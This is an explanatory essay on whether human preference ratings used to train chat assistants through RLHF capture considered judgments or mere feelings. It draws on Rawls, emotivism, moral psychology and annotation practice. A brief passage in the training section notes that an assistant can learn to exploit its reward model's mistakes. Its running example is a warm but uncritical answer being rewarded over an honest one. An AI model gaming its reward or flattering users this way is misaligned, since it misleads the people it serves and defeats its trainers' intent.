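# Do human preference ratings record considered judgments or feelings?

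## What a preference rating is and how it trains a model

A preference rating records a person's verdict on an answer that a language model wrote. It can be a choice between two answers, a score, or a thumbs up or down. Companies that build chat assistants collect these ratings and train on them. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT.

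RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down what makes it good. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and about an hour of these comparisons was enough. Much of what people ask of a chat assistant is similar, since there is no set of correct answers to check advice against.

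A person might ask an assistant for its opinion of her business plan. Answer A is warm but misses a serious flaw, while answer B names the flaw plainly. A rater reads both and clicks on A.

### How people give ratings

In the most common format, a rater compares two answers side by side. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used it to build an early Anthropic assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. Raters can also rank several answers at once, which produces more comparisons for each answer they read. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*,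 had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

A rater can also score one answer by itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) mentions an early trial of scores from 1 to 10. Scores can carry more information than choices, but the team found it hard to judge a labeler's performance from them. Many developers now use a graded comparison, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The format matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work in which the preferences implied by people's scores differed significantly from those implied by their rankings.

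A thumbs up or down usually comes from the user and rates a single answer. Lambert shows such an interface from the Allen Institute for AI and names an algorithm, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, that can learn from these one-sided votes. Unlike a paid rater, the person with the business plan has a stake in the answer. But if she sees only answer A, she has nothing to compare it with and may give it a thumbs up without learning that her plan has a flaw.

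### From one click to a trained model

Before collecting comparisons, the developer has usually trained the model to answer questions using example answers. When the rater clicks on A, that adds one entry to a dataset, consisting of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

The reward model learns from these entries. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

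P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 69% of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

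Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each entry is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. Since our rater chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If she had chosen B, it would have been −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, and the correction would have been larger and in the other direction. Each click on A slightly widens the gap between the two scores. Because the same network scores every answer, the click also raises the scores of other answers that resemble A in ways the network has learned to detect.

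The gap between two answers' scores reflects how the raters' votes split. If 69 raters in 100 choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is 0.8, whether those 69 found A far better or could barely tell the two apart. Bai and colleagues checked whether their reward models' score gaps matched crowdworkers' choices on pairs held back from training. Models trained only on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated, at least for answers like those in the training data. This is good evidence that a reward model can predict raters' choices, but it doesn't show whether those choices record considered judgments or feelings.

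In the last stage, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model only approximates the raters' choices, and the assistant can learn to exploit its mistakes, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the assistant's answers moved away from those of the model it started from. They used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage, so the raters influenced the new answers only through the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the assistant on the same recorded choices without a separate reward model.

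### What the record keeps and what it drops

In the database that Christiano and colleagues describe, each entry holds two clips and the person's choice between them, with a tie entered as half a vote for each clip. The team left out pairs that the person could not compare. The contractors took three to five seconds on an average query, but the entries don't record how long a choice took or the reason for it.

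Later projects collected more detail about preferences but discarded most of it. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight. Lambert describes this reduction as common, with reward models trained on which answer won even when raters used a five- or eight-point scale. A rater who is certain that A is better and one who leans slightly towards it can therefore leave identical entries. So can a rater who checked the plan's figures and one who was tired and liked the tone.

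Statistical methods can partly correct for random slips in ratings. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the better clip, and built that into their formula. The InstructGPT formula has no such term, though averaging over many comparisons still cancels out random errors. But if many raters lean towards warm answers for reasons they would not defend, averaging preserves the lean. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert grants that a reward model at best compresses a many-sided preference into one number, and that it ignores, for instance, how a person's preferences shift as they label successive examples.

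### How far raters agree

If ratings recorded a plain fact about two answers, raters would mostly agree. The early papers measured agreement, and two later ones offer a comparison. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked about helpfulness and safety separately, and *HREF* (2024) collected four human preferences for each pair of answers. The oldest figure in the table comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where labelers compared summaries. Two raters choosing between two answers at random would agree 50% of the time.

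| Source | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with researchers | 73 ± 3% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who produced the training data, with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Other labelers, with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall verdict | 61.65% |
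| *HREF* | Annotators with each other | 67.0% |

The tasks and the people differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Figures of 44% and 38% from 2019 look far worse, but those labelers picked the best of several answers, so they would agree by chance much less often. Ouyang and colleagues call their rates quite high for such a complex task, while Bai and colleagues call theirs poor. The InstructGPT labelers had passed a screening test before they produced training data, but they agreed with each other slightly less than the comparison group, who had not.

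Disagreement among labelers also limits what a reward model can learn. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Labelers agreed with each other about as often.

Some of the disagreement is noise. When the summarization team took the majority verdict of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Some of it reflects how hard the pair is to compare. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on those they had discussed. Some of it comes from asking for one verdict on several qualities. Two raters of the business-plan answers might well agree that A is kinder and B more useful, and still choose different answers. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness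 and 66.53% on safety, both higher than on the overall verdict.

An agreement rate alone cannot distinguish these causes. If every pair has a better answer and each rater independently finds it 84% of the time, two raters will agree on about 73% of pairs. They will also agree on 73% if everyone sees the same winner in 46% of pairs and chooses at random in the rest. The same rate could therefore come from fairly good judges or from raters with no opinion on more than half of the pairs. Even perfect agreement would leave the cause unclear, because raters who are all charmed by the same warmth will all choose A.

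### Where human ratings still enter in 2026

The landmark datasets were collected when people supplied nearly all the feedback. Models now supply more of it, largely because they cost less. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent.

Developers get much of the training signal from three substitutes for human ratings. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, they reward correct answers directly. Otherwise they may use a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model judges the answer on each criterion and the training system combines the results into one reward. A rubric for the business plan might ask whether the answer identifies the most serious risk, and answer A would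 fail that item however pleasant it was. The third substitute is AI feedback, where a model replaces the human rater. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model revises its own answers using written principles and also uses a principle to pick the better of two answers. A reward model then learns from those picks much as it would from a person's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, sets out the current principles. Fortune (2026), reporting on their publication, described the method as an alternative to relying solely on human feedback.

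Developers still use people's preferences, though. In a July summary of Gemini's training data, Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists it too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, mentions workers who help improve the models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

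It is harder to tell how much these ratings contribute. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and that there is little transparency about the process. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others as signs that rubrics, model judgments and programmatic checks now matter in large-scale training. Both claims can be true, since a developer can use all of these methods at once. Lambert reports that academic work finds synthetic preferences about as good as human ones, but that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also describes research that got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

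Human preferences can also shape the rubrics used in place of preference ratings. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls preferences and rubrics the two dominant forms of supervision where rewards cannot be checked, and cites projects that use preference data to train models that write rubrics. If raters like warm answers, those rubrics could also favor warmth.

Human ratings therefore matter most for requests like the one about the business plan, where no program can check the answer and a rubric helps only if its writer thought to ask about flaws. Bai and colleagues wanted crowdworkers for such tasks because people have complex intuitions that they can easily express but engineers cannot easily formalise. They did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Some proposals would train models on what a person would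 approve after long thought, but the ordinary pipeline trains on whatever the rater clicked. An intuition may be the quick verdict of someone who knows business plans, or it may be the pleasure of reading something kind. The dataset stores both in the same way, so a click on A does not show whether the rater judged A better or merely liked it.

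## Decide what would count as a considered judgment and what as a feeling

Deciding whether a click on A was a considered judgment requires a standard for "considered" that doesn't depend on whether A was the right choice. Moral philosophers needed such a standard because they wanted to test ethical principles against people's verdicts on particular cases, and so had to decide which verdicts were good enough to count as evidence. The best-known standard comes from John Rawls.

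### Rawls's conditions

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls first defines a competent judge as someone who has ordinary intelligence, knows what an average person can be expected to know about the world, and knows the facts of the case. Competent judges look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to reconsider, and try to allow for their own biases. They can also imagine what each interest at stake means to the person who has it.

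Rawls takes care not to define competent judges by the verdicts they give. He wants to use their verdicts to support ethical principles, and the argument would be circular if accepting those principles were what made someone competent. A company can easily make the same mistake with raters by keeping only those who agree with its researchers and then citing them as independent evidence that the researchers are right.

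Even a competent judge gives some verdicts that Rawls would not use, so he adds seven conditions on the judgment itself. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict, such as punishment, and must not stand to gain from it. The case must be real, and preferably an ordinary one that isn't especially hard. Before the verdict, there must be a careful inquiry into the facts, and everyone concerned must have a fair chance to give their side. The judge must feel certain. The judgment must be stable, meaning that competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. It must also be intuitive with respect to ethical principles, meaning that the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying a principle.

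By "intuitive", Rawls means that the judge doesn't reach the judgment by systematically applying the principles it will later help to test, which again avoids circularity. The judgment need not be impulsive, since the judge may study the facts at length, think through the effects of each decision, and even use a common-sense rule such as that people ought to keep promises.

A considered judgment, as Rawls describes it, gives no reasons. It states "the felt preference in view of the facts of the case" and of the competing interests. He also thinks the cause of the judgment is irrelevant, and he includes emotional attitudes among the possible causes. An entry in a preference dataset records a choice without a reason, so it has much the same form as a considered judgment, but it doesn't show whether the rater met Rawls's conditions.

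The condition about principles also affects what a company can learn from ratings. Suppose a company tells raters to prefer whichever answer names a risk, and a rater chooses B by applying that rule. Her choice may be careful, but it is better evidence about the company's rule than about what she values. That is a problem if the company wanted to learn what people care about, but not if it wanted someone to apply a standard it had already chosen.

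In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) gives a shorter list that drops stability. He sets aside judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one of the outcomes. The person must be able to decide correctly, have a fair chance to do so, and want to get it right, or at least not want to get it wrong. Rawls adds that similar criteria pick out considered judgments of any kind, which is some reason to apply them to verdicts on business advice as well as justice.

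Rawls also treats considered judgments as open to revision, since even judgments made in good conditions can contain distortions. When a person meets an appealing account of her own sense of justice, she may give up some judgments that don't fit it, especially if she finds an explanation that undermines her confidence in them. She reaches what Rawls calls reflective equilibrium once she has weighed the alternatives and either revised her judgments or kept them. He doubts that anyone can fully reach it, but a rater could take a small step towards it. If she chose A but also tells her friends never to trust an adviser who only praises, her two views are in tension, and on reflection she might drop one.

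### Where the conditions fit ratings badly

Few people will meet both the condition about knowledge and the condition about having no stake. The woman who wrote the business plan knows it best, but she also has the most to gain from hearing that it is good. A paid rater has no stake in the plan, but may know nothing about the trade it describes. Anyone who collects ratings therefore has to decide whether a lack of knowledge or a personal stake does less harm.

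Requiring stability between judges also looks too strict for preference ratings. Rawls requires it because one can't be confident in a judgment that competent people dispute. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and a third don't know, he counts none of their verdicts as considered. That is reasonable for questions of justice, but two people can have settled and different preferences about how bluntly they want to hear bad news. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls declines to ask whether the same principles lie behind different people's considered judgments. It makes more sense to require that the same person would give the same verdict again, and to treat disagreement between people as a separate question.

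Confidence is the condition that developers come closest to applying. When the Anthropic team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, it kept the verdicts that raters felt surer of. But a rater can feel sure that response A is better because she missed a flaw in it. Rawls calls this feeling certitude and distinguishes it from certainty, which is a relation between a claim and the evidence for it.

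Edward, in *Three assumptions of Rawlsian reflective equilibrium*, doubts that calm and confident states are always the ones to trust. People disagree about which states distort judgment, and a mystic may put most faith in experiences that a more sober reader would exclude. His more useful example is someone who hears a strong argument for doing something from a very skilled arguer, feels uneasy about it, and decides not to do it. Edward thinks that being open to such unease is part of ordinary decency, though he grants that the feeling can easily be wrong. A rater who finds A's praise slightly too smooth, but can't say why, feels a similar unease, and a developer that throws out every hesitant verdict would throw out hers.

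### Approval as the expression of an attitude

Rawls leaves open what kind of mental state a judgment is. Ayer, one of the emotivists of the 1930s, argues in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that a value judgment adds nothing to the facts. Someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that he stole the money. Adding "wrongly" is like saying "You stole that money" in a tone of horror. Ayer says the account also covers aesthetic judgments, so it is natural to extend it to "answer A is better".

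Ayer thought that people who make value judgments are expressing their feelings, not reporting them. A person who says "I am bored" makes a statement, which is false if she is not bored. She can also express boredom through her tone of voice while talking about something else, without stating that she is bored. On this view, a rater who clicks on A would be expressing a feeling in the same way. The click might be careless or insincere, but the rater could not be mistaken in preferring A, because the click would not be a claim that could be false.

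This changes how to interpret an agreement rate. If raters are all trying to find out which answer is better, and each is right more often than not, a majority of three will usually be more accurate than one rater. If they are expressing attitudes, the majority shows which attitude is more common, and the rater who disagreed has not made an error.

Ayer still leaves a lot of room for argument. He thinks that people who seem to be disputing a question of value are really disputing the facts, each hoping that the other's attitude will change once they agree about what happened. This often works, because people who argue with each other have usually had a similar moral education. Someone can show a rater a flaw in A that she missed when she chose it. If she agrees that the flaw is serious and still prefers A, Ayer would say that there is nothing left to argue about.

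Stevenson (1937), in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, gives a milder version. He grants that ethical judgments always contain some description, but he thinks people use them mainly to influence each other. He says his view differs from earlier ones as irrigating a desert differs from describing it. Most of his analysis concerns the non-moral use of "good", so it suits ratings well. He first approximates "This is good" as "I do like this; do so as well". He then corrects this, because people can't come to like something just by trying, and "good" influences them through suggestion.

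RLHF comes close to Stevenson's picture. A rater expresses a preference for A by clicking on it, and training then makes the assistant write more answers like A. A user who gives a thumbs up because she wants more of the same is using her rating to influence the assistant. A paid rater who thinks only about the two answers on the screen may not be trying to influence it, although her click has the same effect.

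Stevenson also separates disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest. When one person wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony, they disagree in interest, possibly because they disagree in belief. The disagreement might end when one of them learns that Greta Garbo is in the film. But a sympathetic person and a cold one might agree on every consequence of a public dole and still differ over whether it is good. Raters who split over A and B could be in either situation. One may have missed the flaw, or both may have seen it but one cares more about encouragement. Telling them both about the flaw would settle only the disagreement in belief.

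He adds that people can settle a disagreement by changing each other's temperament, for example with a moving description of how the poor suffer. He doesn't scorn this method, but he does not call it rational. So if a rater switches to B after a stirring speech about honesty, the switch is little evidence that her new verdict is more considered than the old one.

### How expressivists separate better attitudes from worse ones

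Emotivism is an early form of non-cognitivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes non-cognitivism as the view that moral sentences typically express attitudes closer to desire or approval than to belief. Cognitivists hold that moral sentences express beliefs, which can be true or false. Expressivism is a broader term for theories that explain the meaning of such sentences by the attitudes they express. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* notes that philosophers often distinguish attitudes from beliefs by direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it.

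Later expressivists wanted to allow that one's own moral views might be wrong. Simon Blackburn gave the standard account of what this means. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge, 2015) explains it this way: a person who says "I believe this, but I might be mistaken" is worried that some improving change, such as learning a relevant fact, would lead her to abandon the belief. On this account, a liking for A that would vanish once the rater understood the flaw is a worse attitude than one that would remain, even if neither states a fact.

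Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this account explains many worries about error but argues that it fails for fundamental moral error, which is error so deep that no change the person would regard as an improvement would remove it. A person can suspect others of such error. But if being mistaken just means that one's view would change under improvement, she can't suspect it of a view of her own that no improvement would change. Expressivists have offered several replies, and philosophers still disagree about whether they work. Egan's argument is a warning for anyone testing ratings, because a rater could keep a preference through any amount of further thought and still have a bias that her own way of thinking never exposes.

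### Whether a feeling needs a thought first

Psychologists in the 1980s argued over whether a person can like something before evaluating it. Robert Zajonc argued that a person can in *Feeling and Thinking: Preferences Need No Inferences* (1980). That year he and William Kunst-Wilson reported an experiment in which people saw irregular octagons for a thousandth of a second each. They later looked at pairs of octagons, one old and one new. They picked the old one 48% of the time when asked which they had seen before, which is no better than guessing, and 60% of the time when asked which they liked.

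Richard Lazarus replied in 1982 that emotion always requires appraisal, an evaluation of what something means for one's own well-being. Since appraisal can be instant and unconscious, people who failed to recognise an octagon may still have appraised it. Lazarus could cite earlier experiments in which people watching a film of a painful ritual operation showed fewer bodily signs of stress when the soundtrack denied the pain or described the scene in a detached way. He also questioned whether a mild preference between two shapes is an emotion.

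Much of this dispute was about how broadly to define "cognition". Lazarus has a good case if the word covers any processing that picks out what matters to a person, but the octagon study is evidence against him if it means conscious recognition or inference. Raters may prefer a style of answer partly because they have seen so much of it, without knowing that this is the reason, though the octagon study doesn't come close to testing that. A rater's feeling about an answer may also already contain an evaluation of it.

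*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) summarises the version of dual-process theory that Daniel Kahneman made famous, in which System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. It may be a mistake to assign feelings to System 1 and considered judgments to System 2. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who both helped develop the theory, warned against a similar step in 2013. They called it a persistent fallacy to blame fast processes for all bad thinking and to assume that slow ones lead to correct answers. They define the slow kind of process by its use of working memory, and treat speed as only a common correlate.

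Someone who has reviewed a thousand business plans may see at a glance a flaw that a beginner misses after ten minutes of reasoning. Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that such quick judgments deserve trust when the field has regular patterns and the person has had a chance to learn them, usually from feedback. Rating answers provides little such feedback. A person who compares business advice all day never learns which businesses failed, so any skill she has probably comes from elsewhere.

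Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose an alternative to dual-process accounts. They suggest that people mostly act by completing patterns, as if answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" Many norms become automatic, which would explain why people enforce them consistently but often struggle to give reasons for them. On this theory, a rater might choose A with little feeling or reasoning, because a polite person would choose the friendly answer. Leibo and colleagues also treat rationality as conformity to a community's standards of justification, so an engineer and a counsellor could differ over what counts as a good reason to choose B. They argue mainly that the theory explains known facts more simply than its rivals, so its account of ratings is a possibility rather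 than an established finding.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and then look for reasons to support them, much as a lawyer does for a client. If he is right, asking people for their reasons may not show how good their verdicts are. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a new view in private, and that more often someone else's argument gives them a new intuition.

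Haidt's most famous evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a verdict while admitting that they can't justify it. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 University of Virginia students in a 2000 study that they never formally published. In one story, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. About 80% of the students condemned them. In another, a woman who works in a laboratory eats a piece of a human body due for disposal, and about 87% condemned her. Whenever a student named a harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled it out. Many students gave up one reason after another but kept the verdict, saying that they just knew it was wrong.

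Thirty students is a small sample, and the interviewer had to decide when a reason had failed. In 2015, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman re-examined the Julie and Mark story and found that many people did not believe the sex would be harmless, while others thought breaking such a norm was wrong in itself. When the researchers excluded everyone who held either view, hardly any dumbfounded people remained. Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in 2020 that people can endorse a reason on a questionnaire without basing their verdict on it. They accepted a reason only if people could state it themselves or applied it consistently to other cases, and by this rule they still found dumbfounding in three studies.

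Some people probably are dumbfounded, but the original interviews overstated how often this happens. A person who can't defend a verdict in an interview may still have had a reason for it, especially if she doesn't believe what the interviewer tells her to assume. Similarly, a rater who chooses B and can't explain why may have reacted to the flaw.

Peter Railton took this thought further in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He agrees that intuitions are largely affective, but argues that the affective system learns from evidence. It builds expectations of value and risk from experience and corrects them when things turn out differently. A feeling can therefore carry information the person can't put into words. In Railton's view, people who condemn Julie and Mark may be responding to the risk the two took with each other, which the happy ending does not remove. A brother and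 sister who played Russian roulette and enjoyed it would also have been reckless, even if nobody was hurt.

Some of the evidence for this kind of learning comes from a card game in which certain decks lose money in the long run. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to choose one, before they could say what was wrong with them. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully in 2004, they found that players knew much more than the earlier questions had revealed. It is still plausible that people's feelings adjust to outcomes, but less certain that this happens before they consciously know which decks are bad.

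Even if Railton is right, a feeling is only as reliable as the experience that formed it. Someone whose only blunt colleagues were hostile may have learned to distrust bluntness. Her dislike of B is then a learned response to evidence, but it still misleads her about the plan.

### Why the source of a verdict doesn't settle its quality

Suppose a retired accountant reads answer A and feels slightly alarmed because its praise for the business plan skips over the months when the business will have no cash. She clicks on B within seconds and could say only that A felt wrong. Her verdict is an affective reaction, and an apt one, because running out of money is a good reason for alarm.

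Another rater enjoys the warmth of A, chooses it, and then writes three sentences about its clear structure. Everything he writes may be true, but if he would have chosen A with a muddled structure too, those sentences are a rationalisation, a justification he found after making his choice. Sorting these two raters by whether they gave reasons would misclassify both.

A person can also make a correct judgment while acting mainly from self-interest. Edward describes a hostess who has to take the last slice of a cake. She cuts equal slices mainly because any other division might leave her with a small piece, but she is still right when she tells her guests that equal slices are fair.

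A rating can therefore be both a considered judgment and an affective reaction, as the accountant's was. It is affective if it came from a feeling, and considered if the rater was in a position to judge and the verdict holds up. A rating can also be neither, as when someone clicks at random to finish a shift. This makes the practical problem easier, because there are ways to check how well a rating holds up, even though nobody can look up where it came from.

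### Four checks

For Rawls, a considered judgment must come from someone in a position to judge. The rater needs to see the plan as well as both answers, know enough about business to recognise the flaw, and have time to read. She should also have nothing to gain from either verdict. A worker who loses pay for disagreeing with colleagues does not meet this condition, because she has a reason to guess what they will choose. A researcher can check these conditions for a whole batch of ratings at once, because everyone in the batch works under much the same arrangements.

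A considered judgment should be stable: the rater should give the same verdict if she sees the same pair again later, with the answers in the other order and no memory of having seen them. This is Rawls's 1951 stability condition, narrowed to one person. Stability alone is weak evidence of a considered judgment, because prejudices are stable too.

A considered judgment responds to relevant features, so a verdict on advice should change when the quality of the advice changes. A should gain votes if we rewrite it to point out the flaw while staying warm, or if we correct the plan so that it deserves A's praise. An irrelevant change, such as a different typeface, should make no difference. The man who praised A's structure would fail this test, which doesn't rely on anyone's account of their own reasons.

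Somebody has to decide which features are relevant, though, because an experiment can't determine that. Warmth may well be relevant if the person asked for encouragement, but less so if she asked whether to invest her savings. Before seeing the results, whoever runs the check should write down what the ratings are for and which features matter for that purpose. Otherwise they can too easily call whatever influenced the raters relevant.

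If a verdict is a considered judgment, the rater should keep it after she has learned the facts she missed and had time to think. This test follows from reflective equilibrium and from Blackburn's account of error. But Haidt's students also kept their verdicts through every objection, so the test alone can't distinguish a well-founded verdict from one held out of stubbornness. Keeping a verdict counts for more when the rater has changed her verdicts on other pairs as the quality of the advice changed.

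We can reasonably call a rating considered to the extent that it passes all four checks. A failure is harder to interpret, because very different kinds of raters can fail the same check.

| Check | What a failure suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fit conditions | The rater was badly placed to judge | Whether this verdict is wrong, since people sometimes judge well in poor conditions |
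| Stability | She has no settled preference between these two answers | Whether she has no opinion at all (a non-attitude), formed one on the spot (a constructed preference), clicked carelessly, found the answers almost equal, or learned something in between |
| Response to relevant features | Her verdict doesn't depend on the feature that changed | Whether a feeling outweighed it, she skimmed, she couldn't recognise the flaw, or she saw it and cared more about something else |
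| Survival of further thought | She no longer endorses her first verdict | Whether the first verdict was a feeling or an honest judgment on fewer facts, and whether the second is any better, since being asked for reasons can also make some choices worse |

No failure in the table is specific to feeling. A rater who skims, a rater with no opinion and a rater charmed by A's warmth may all ignore the flaw. Telling them apart requires combining the checks. The charmed rater will probably choose A again next week and choose warm answers about other plans too, so her verdicts are stable and change with the tone but not with the quality of the advice. The other two will not favour warm answers, unless they relied on tone because it was the easiest thing to notice. More time and a reason to read closely should improve the skimmer's ratings but will do little for someone with no view about business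 plans.

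## Find out how the ratings were made

Whether raters can make a considered judgment depends largely on what the developer asks them to do, what they know and how much time they have. Some developers have published their instructions, journalists have obtained a few others, and researchers have recently begun to record what raters read before they give a rating.

### What the instructions ask

In its guidelines for the InstructGPT labelers, OpenAI asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each term. A helpful answer, for example, follows the user's intention and doesn't ramble. In borderline cases, labelers had to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was helping them with the task. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the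 final evaluations. A labeler who compared the same two answers at both stages could therefore follow the guidelines and prefer a different one each time.

Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers much less, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "honest" meant. This avoids the problem Rawls saw in verdicts reached by applying a rule, but it makes the results harder to interpret. One worker may take "helpful" to mean improving the business plan, and another may take it to mean encouraging the writer to continue, so they would be judging the replies by different standards.

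The Anthropic workers did have the advantage of rating replies to their own messages, so they knew what they had wanted. The InstructGPT labelers mostly rated answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler who sees only the prompt may misjudge what the customer meant. A labeler judging replies about the business plan would have to guess whether the writer wanted encouragement or a warning.

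Some newer projects require more from annotators. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset that Nvidia released in 2025, annotators made a graded choice and wrote a short justification, and specialists handled the scientific and coding tasks. Commercial rating work doesn't always meet that standard. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors rating answers from Google's Gemini through an outsourcing firm, GlobalLogic, could no longer skip a prompt because they lacked the expertise to judge it. Under new guidelines, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they didn't know the field. That note only helps if someone keeps it with the rating. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that one Gemini rater's time limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words per answer. In that time, a rater can easily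 notice that answer A is friendly but may not be able to find a cash-flow problem in an unfamiliar trade.

A thumbs up or down usually comes with no instructions and takes about a second. The woman who wrote the business plan knows better than any contractor what she wanted from the answer. But her thumbs up could mean that the advice seemed sound, that it cheered her up, or that it was better than the previous answer. Most users probably never click, so the ratings may come mainly from people who felt strongly about the answer.

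### Other questions a rater may be answering

Even with clear instructions, raters may not answer the question they were asked. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick argued in 2002 that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a rater who doesn't know a trade will struggle to tell whether advice about it is correct, so they may instead rate how good it sounds, which is easier to judge.

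Raters can also have their own idea of what feedback is for. In a study that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal reported in 2006, 18 people taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a computer game. The trainers could use the mouse at any moment to send a reward, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The learning algorithm treated each reward as feedback on the robot's last action, but many trainers also used rewards to guide its next one. Most gave more praise than criticism, even early in training, when the robot got little right. Thomaz and Breazeal interpreted the extra praise as encouragement. When they later gave trainers a separate way to encourage the robot, the ordinary rewards became more balanced, although praise still outnumbered criticism.

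James MacGlashan and colleagues showed in 2017 that trainers also judge an action against what they have come to expect. Online workers gave feedback to a simulated agent whose final behaviour was the same for everyone. For some workers this behaviour was an improvement on what they had seen before, and for others it was a decline. Those who had seen the agent improve gave the more positive feedback. The team proposed that such feedback tracks what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

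A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and V is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual. As the agent's usual behaviour improves, V rises and the same action earns less praise. If users of chat assistants give feedback in this way, a warm answer might get a thumbs up from someone used to a curt assistant and nothing from someone used to a warm one. A developer who pools their ratings would be combining ratings made against different standards.

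A side-by-side comparison avoids much of this problem, because the rater holds both answers to the same expectations and only the difference between them counts. But raters' beliefs about what the model can do still influence their choices. Someone comparing driving routes, for example, might prefer a short route along a cliff only if they believe the driver is skilled. In a study with human participants, described in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Sylee Dandekar and colleagues found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. Their simulations also suggested that labelers often do better not to assume that the agent will act perfectly.

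Something similar could happen with text. A rater who thinks assistants can't do arithmetic may prefer an answer that sends the woman to an accountant over one that works through her cash flow correctly. The rater may have thought hard about that choice, but it partly reflects her opinion of assistants in general.

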